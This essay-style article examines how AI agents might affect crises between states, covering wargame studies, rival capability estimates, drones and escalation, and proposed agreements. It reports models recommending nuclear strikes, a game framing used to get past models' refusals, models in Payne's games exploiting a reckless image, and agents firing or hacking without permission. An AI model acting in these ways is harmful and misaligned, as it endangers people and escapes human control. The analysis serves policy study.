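The language a model reasons in can change its answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched nearly every time in any language. Several models refused to answer the question directly, so Touchent presented it as a move in a board game, in which launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence about real crises, but an army that tests a model only in English may not know how it behaves when an ally's staff use it in another language.

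These experiments give good reason not to ask a language model what to do in a nuclear crisis, but they don't show that a president with an AI adviser would be more likely to start a war. Automation bias could lead officials to accept an aggressive recommendation, but they might also recoil from it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and none of these studies gave human teams an AI adviser. Researchers could test the effect of one by repeating the Taiwan Strait game and giving half of the teams an adviser.

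### Misjudging a rival's strength

Governments can count some weapons from a distance. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped show that it had very few. Drones are harder to count, but governments can roughly estimate their numbers from factories, imports and wrecks.

Software is much harder to count than hardware. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and an army can go from one copy of an agent to ten thousand overnight. Even Pentagon officials gave incompatible totals for GenAI.mil within two days. An accurate count of users would still not show whether the agents helped.

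A state also struggles to prove that its AI agents are capable. It can parade its tanks without weakening them, but if it shows a rival how its agents would break into the rival's network, the rival will fix the flaw they rely on. Governments therefore have to guess how capable their rivals' agents are, and officials tend to be overconfident even about facts they could look up.

Wrong guesses can cause wars because states bargain according to what they think would happen if they fought. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. State A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning all of it. It expects to gain 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it will not settle for less. State B thinks A's chance is only 40%. It expects to keep 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting, so it will give up at most 50, and no division satisfies both.

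If both put A's chance at 55%, A would accept anything above 45 and B would give up anything below 65, so they could make a deal. In general, a deal is possible only if

(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) × *V* ≤ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are A's and B's estimates of A's chance of winning, *V* is the value of the territory and the *c*'s are the costs of war. Secret software could widen the gap between the two estimates if each side knows how good its own agents are and underrates the other's.

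Overestimating a rival, by contrast, usually makes a state more cautious, which in this model makes a deal easier. But if leaders think the rival's lead is growing, they may decide to fight now instead of later from a weaker position. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who wrongly believed that the enemy's AI agents had located their missiles might launch them before they were destroyed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect policymakers to overestimate military AI for fear of investing too little, and think this could drive an arms race.

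AI agents could plausibly make crises between states more dangerous, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The danger may also be smaller than it seems from the secrecy around agents. If armed forces have to reorganise to gain much from agents, rivals can watch for changes in headquarters, training and exercises, which are harder to hide than code.

### Why machines might keep crises calmer

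In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with 28 people with military experience, in seven teams. An imaginary country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and none of them proposed military strikes. The other three were told that its crew of four had died, and all of them proposed strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

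The discussions help to explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked, for example, about sending the enemy a bill, and one said that they were "not going to war over a Predator". In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

But states may also use drones more often because they risk less. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot drones down if they expect no retaliation. According to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), he now argues that drones have made the use of force more common without causing the escalation people feared.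 The total danger depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones make each incident a third as likely to escalate, the danger falls by a third when the number of incidents doubles, but rises by two-thirds when there are five times as many.

The finding applies only partly to AI agents. A government that loses an agent, or a computer running one, has no dead crew to avenge. But Lin-Greenberg's teams were responding to the loss of their own machine. If an agent kills another country's soldiers, that country's leaders may not care that no human gave the order. Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

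Better information might also calm crises. Drones can spot preparations for an attack early enough for the other side to move forces and deter it. Lin-Greenberg credits this argument, known as "deterrence by detection", to a 2020 analysis by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim. The publisher's summary of his book *The Remote Revolution* makes a similar point about intelligence that averts conflict. AI agents could search far more images and reports than analysts can, and could reassure a government that a rival's exercise was only an exercise. Information is most likely to help when it corrects a false alarm like this. If it revealed where a rival keeps its nuclear missiles, it could make both sides more nervous.

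### What governments could agree

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed that all nuclear-armed states join this agreement or each make its own declaration. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine except Israel and North Korea have now made some such commitment.

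| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | An agent launching weapons by itself | Bad advice to the person in control, and escalation below the nuclear level |
| Talks about AI in military systems | Some false beliefs about a rival's strength or plans | Claims that nobody can check |
| Notice of incidents | A government mistaking an accident for an attack | Fighting that spreads before the notice arrives |
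| Repeated tests of advice, with varied wording and deadlines | Use of models that give aggressive or erratic answers | The behaviour of a rival's models |
| Human approval before patrols return fire | Exchanges of fire between machines | Mistakes by the people who approve |

The nuclear commitment is worth having, and most leaders have their own reasons to keep it. But it is hard to verify, and a president could keep it and still approve a launch because of an agent's false warning. Chatham House therefore also recommends renewed talks in which nuclear-armed states explain how they see the role of AI in their forces. Such talks could correct some exaggerated fears, but no government will describe its best cyber agents to a rival.

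Sharing information about incidents addresses a problem in Payne's games, where only the player who had an accident knew that it was one, and some models then tried to benefit from looking reckless. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Governments could make a similar promise about agents that fire or break into a network without permission. A state that had attacked deliberately could still claim that its software had malfunctioned, so a notice would be more convincing if the state sending it also stopped the agent, handed over some of its activity logs and paid for the damage.
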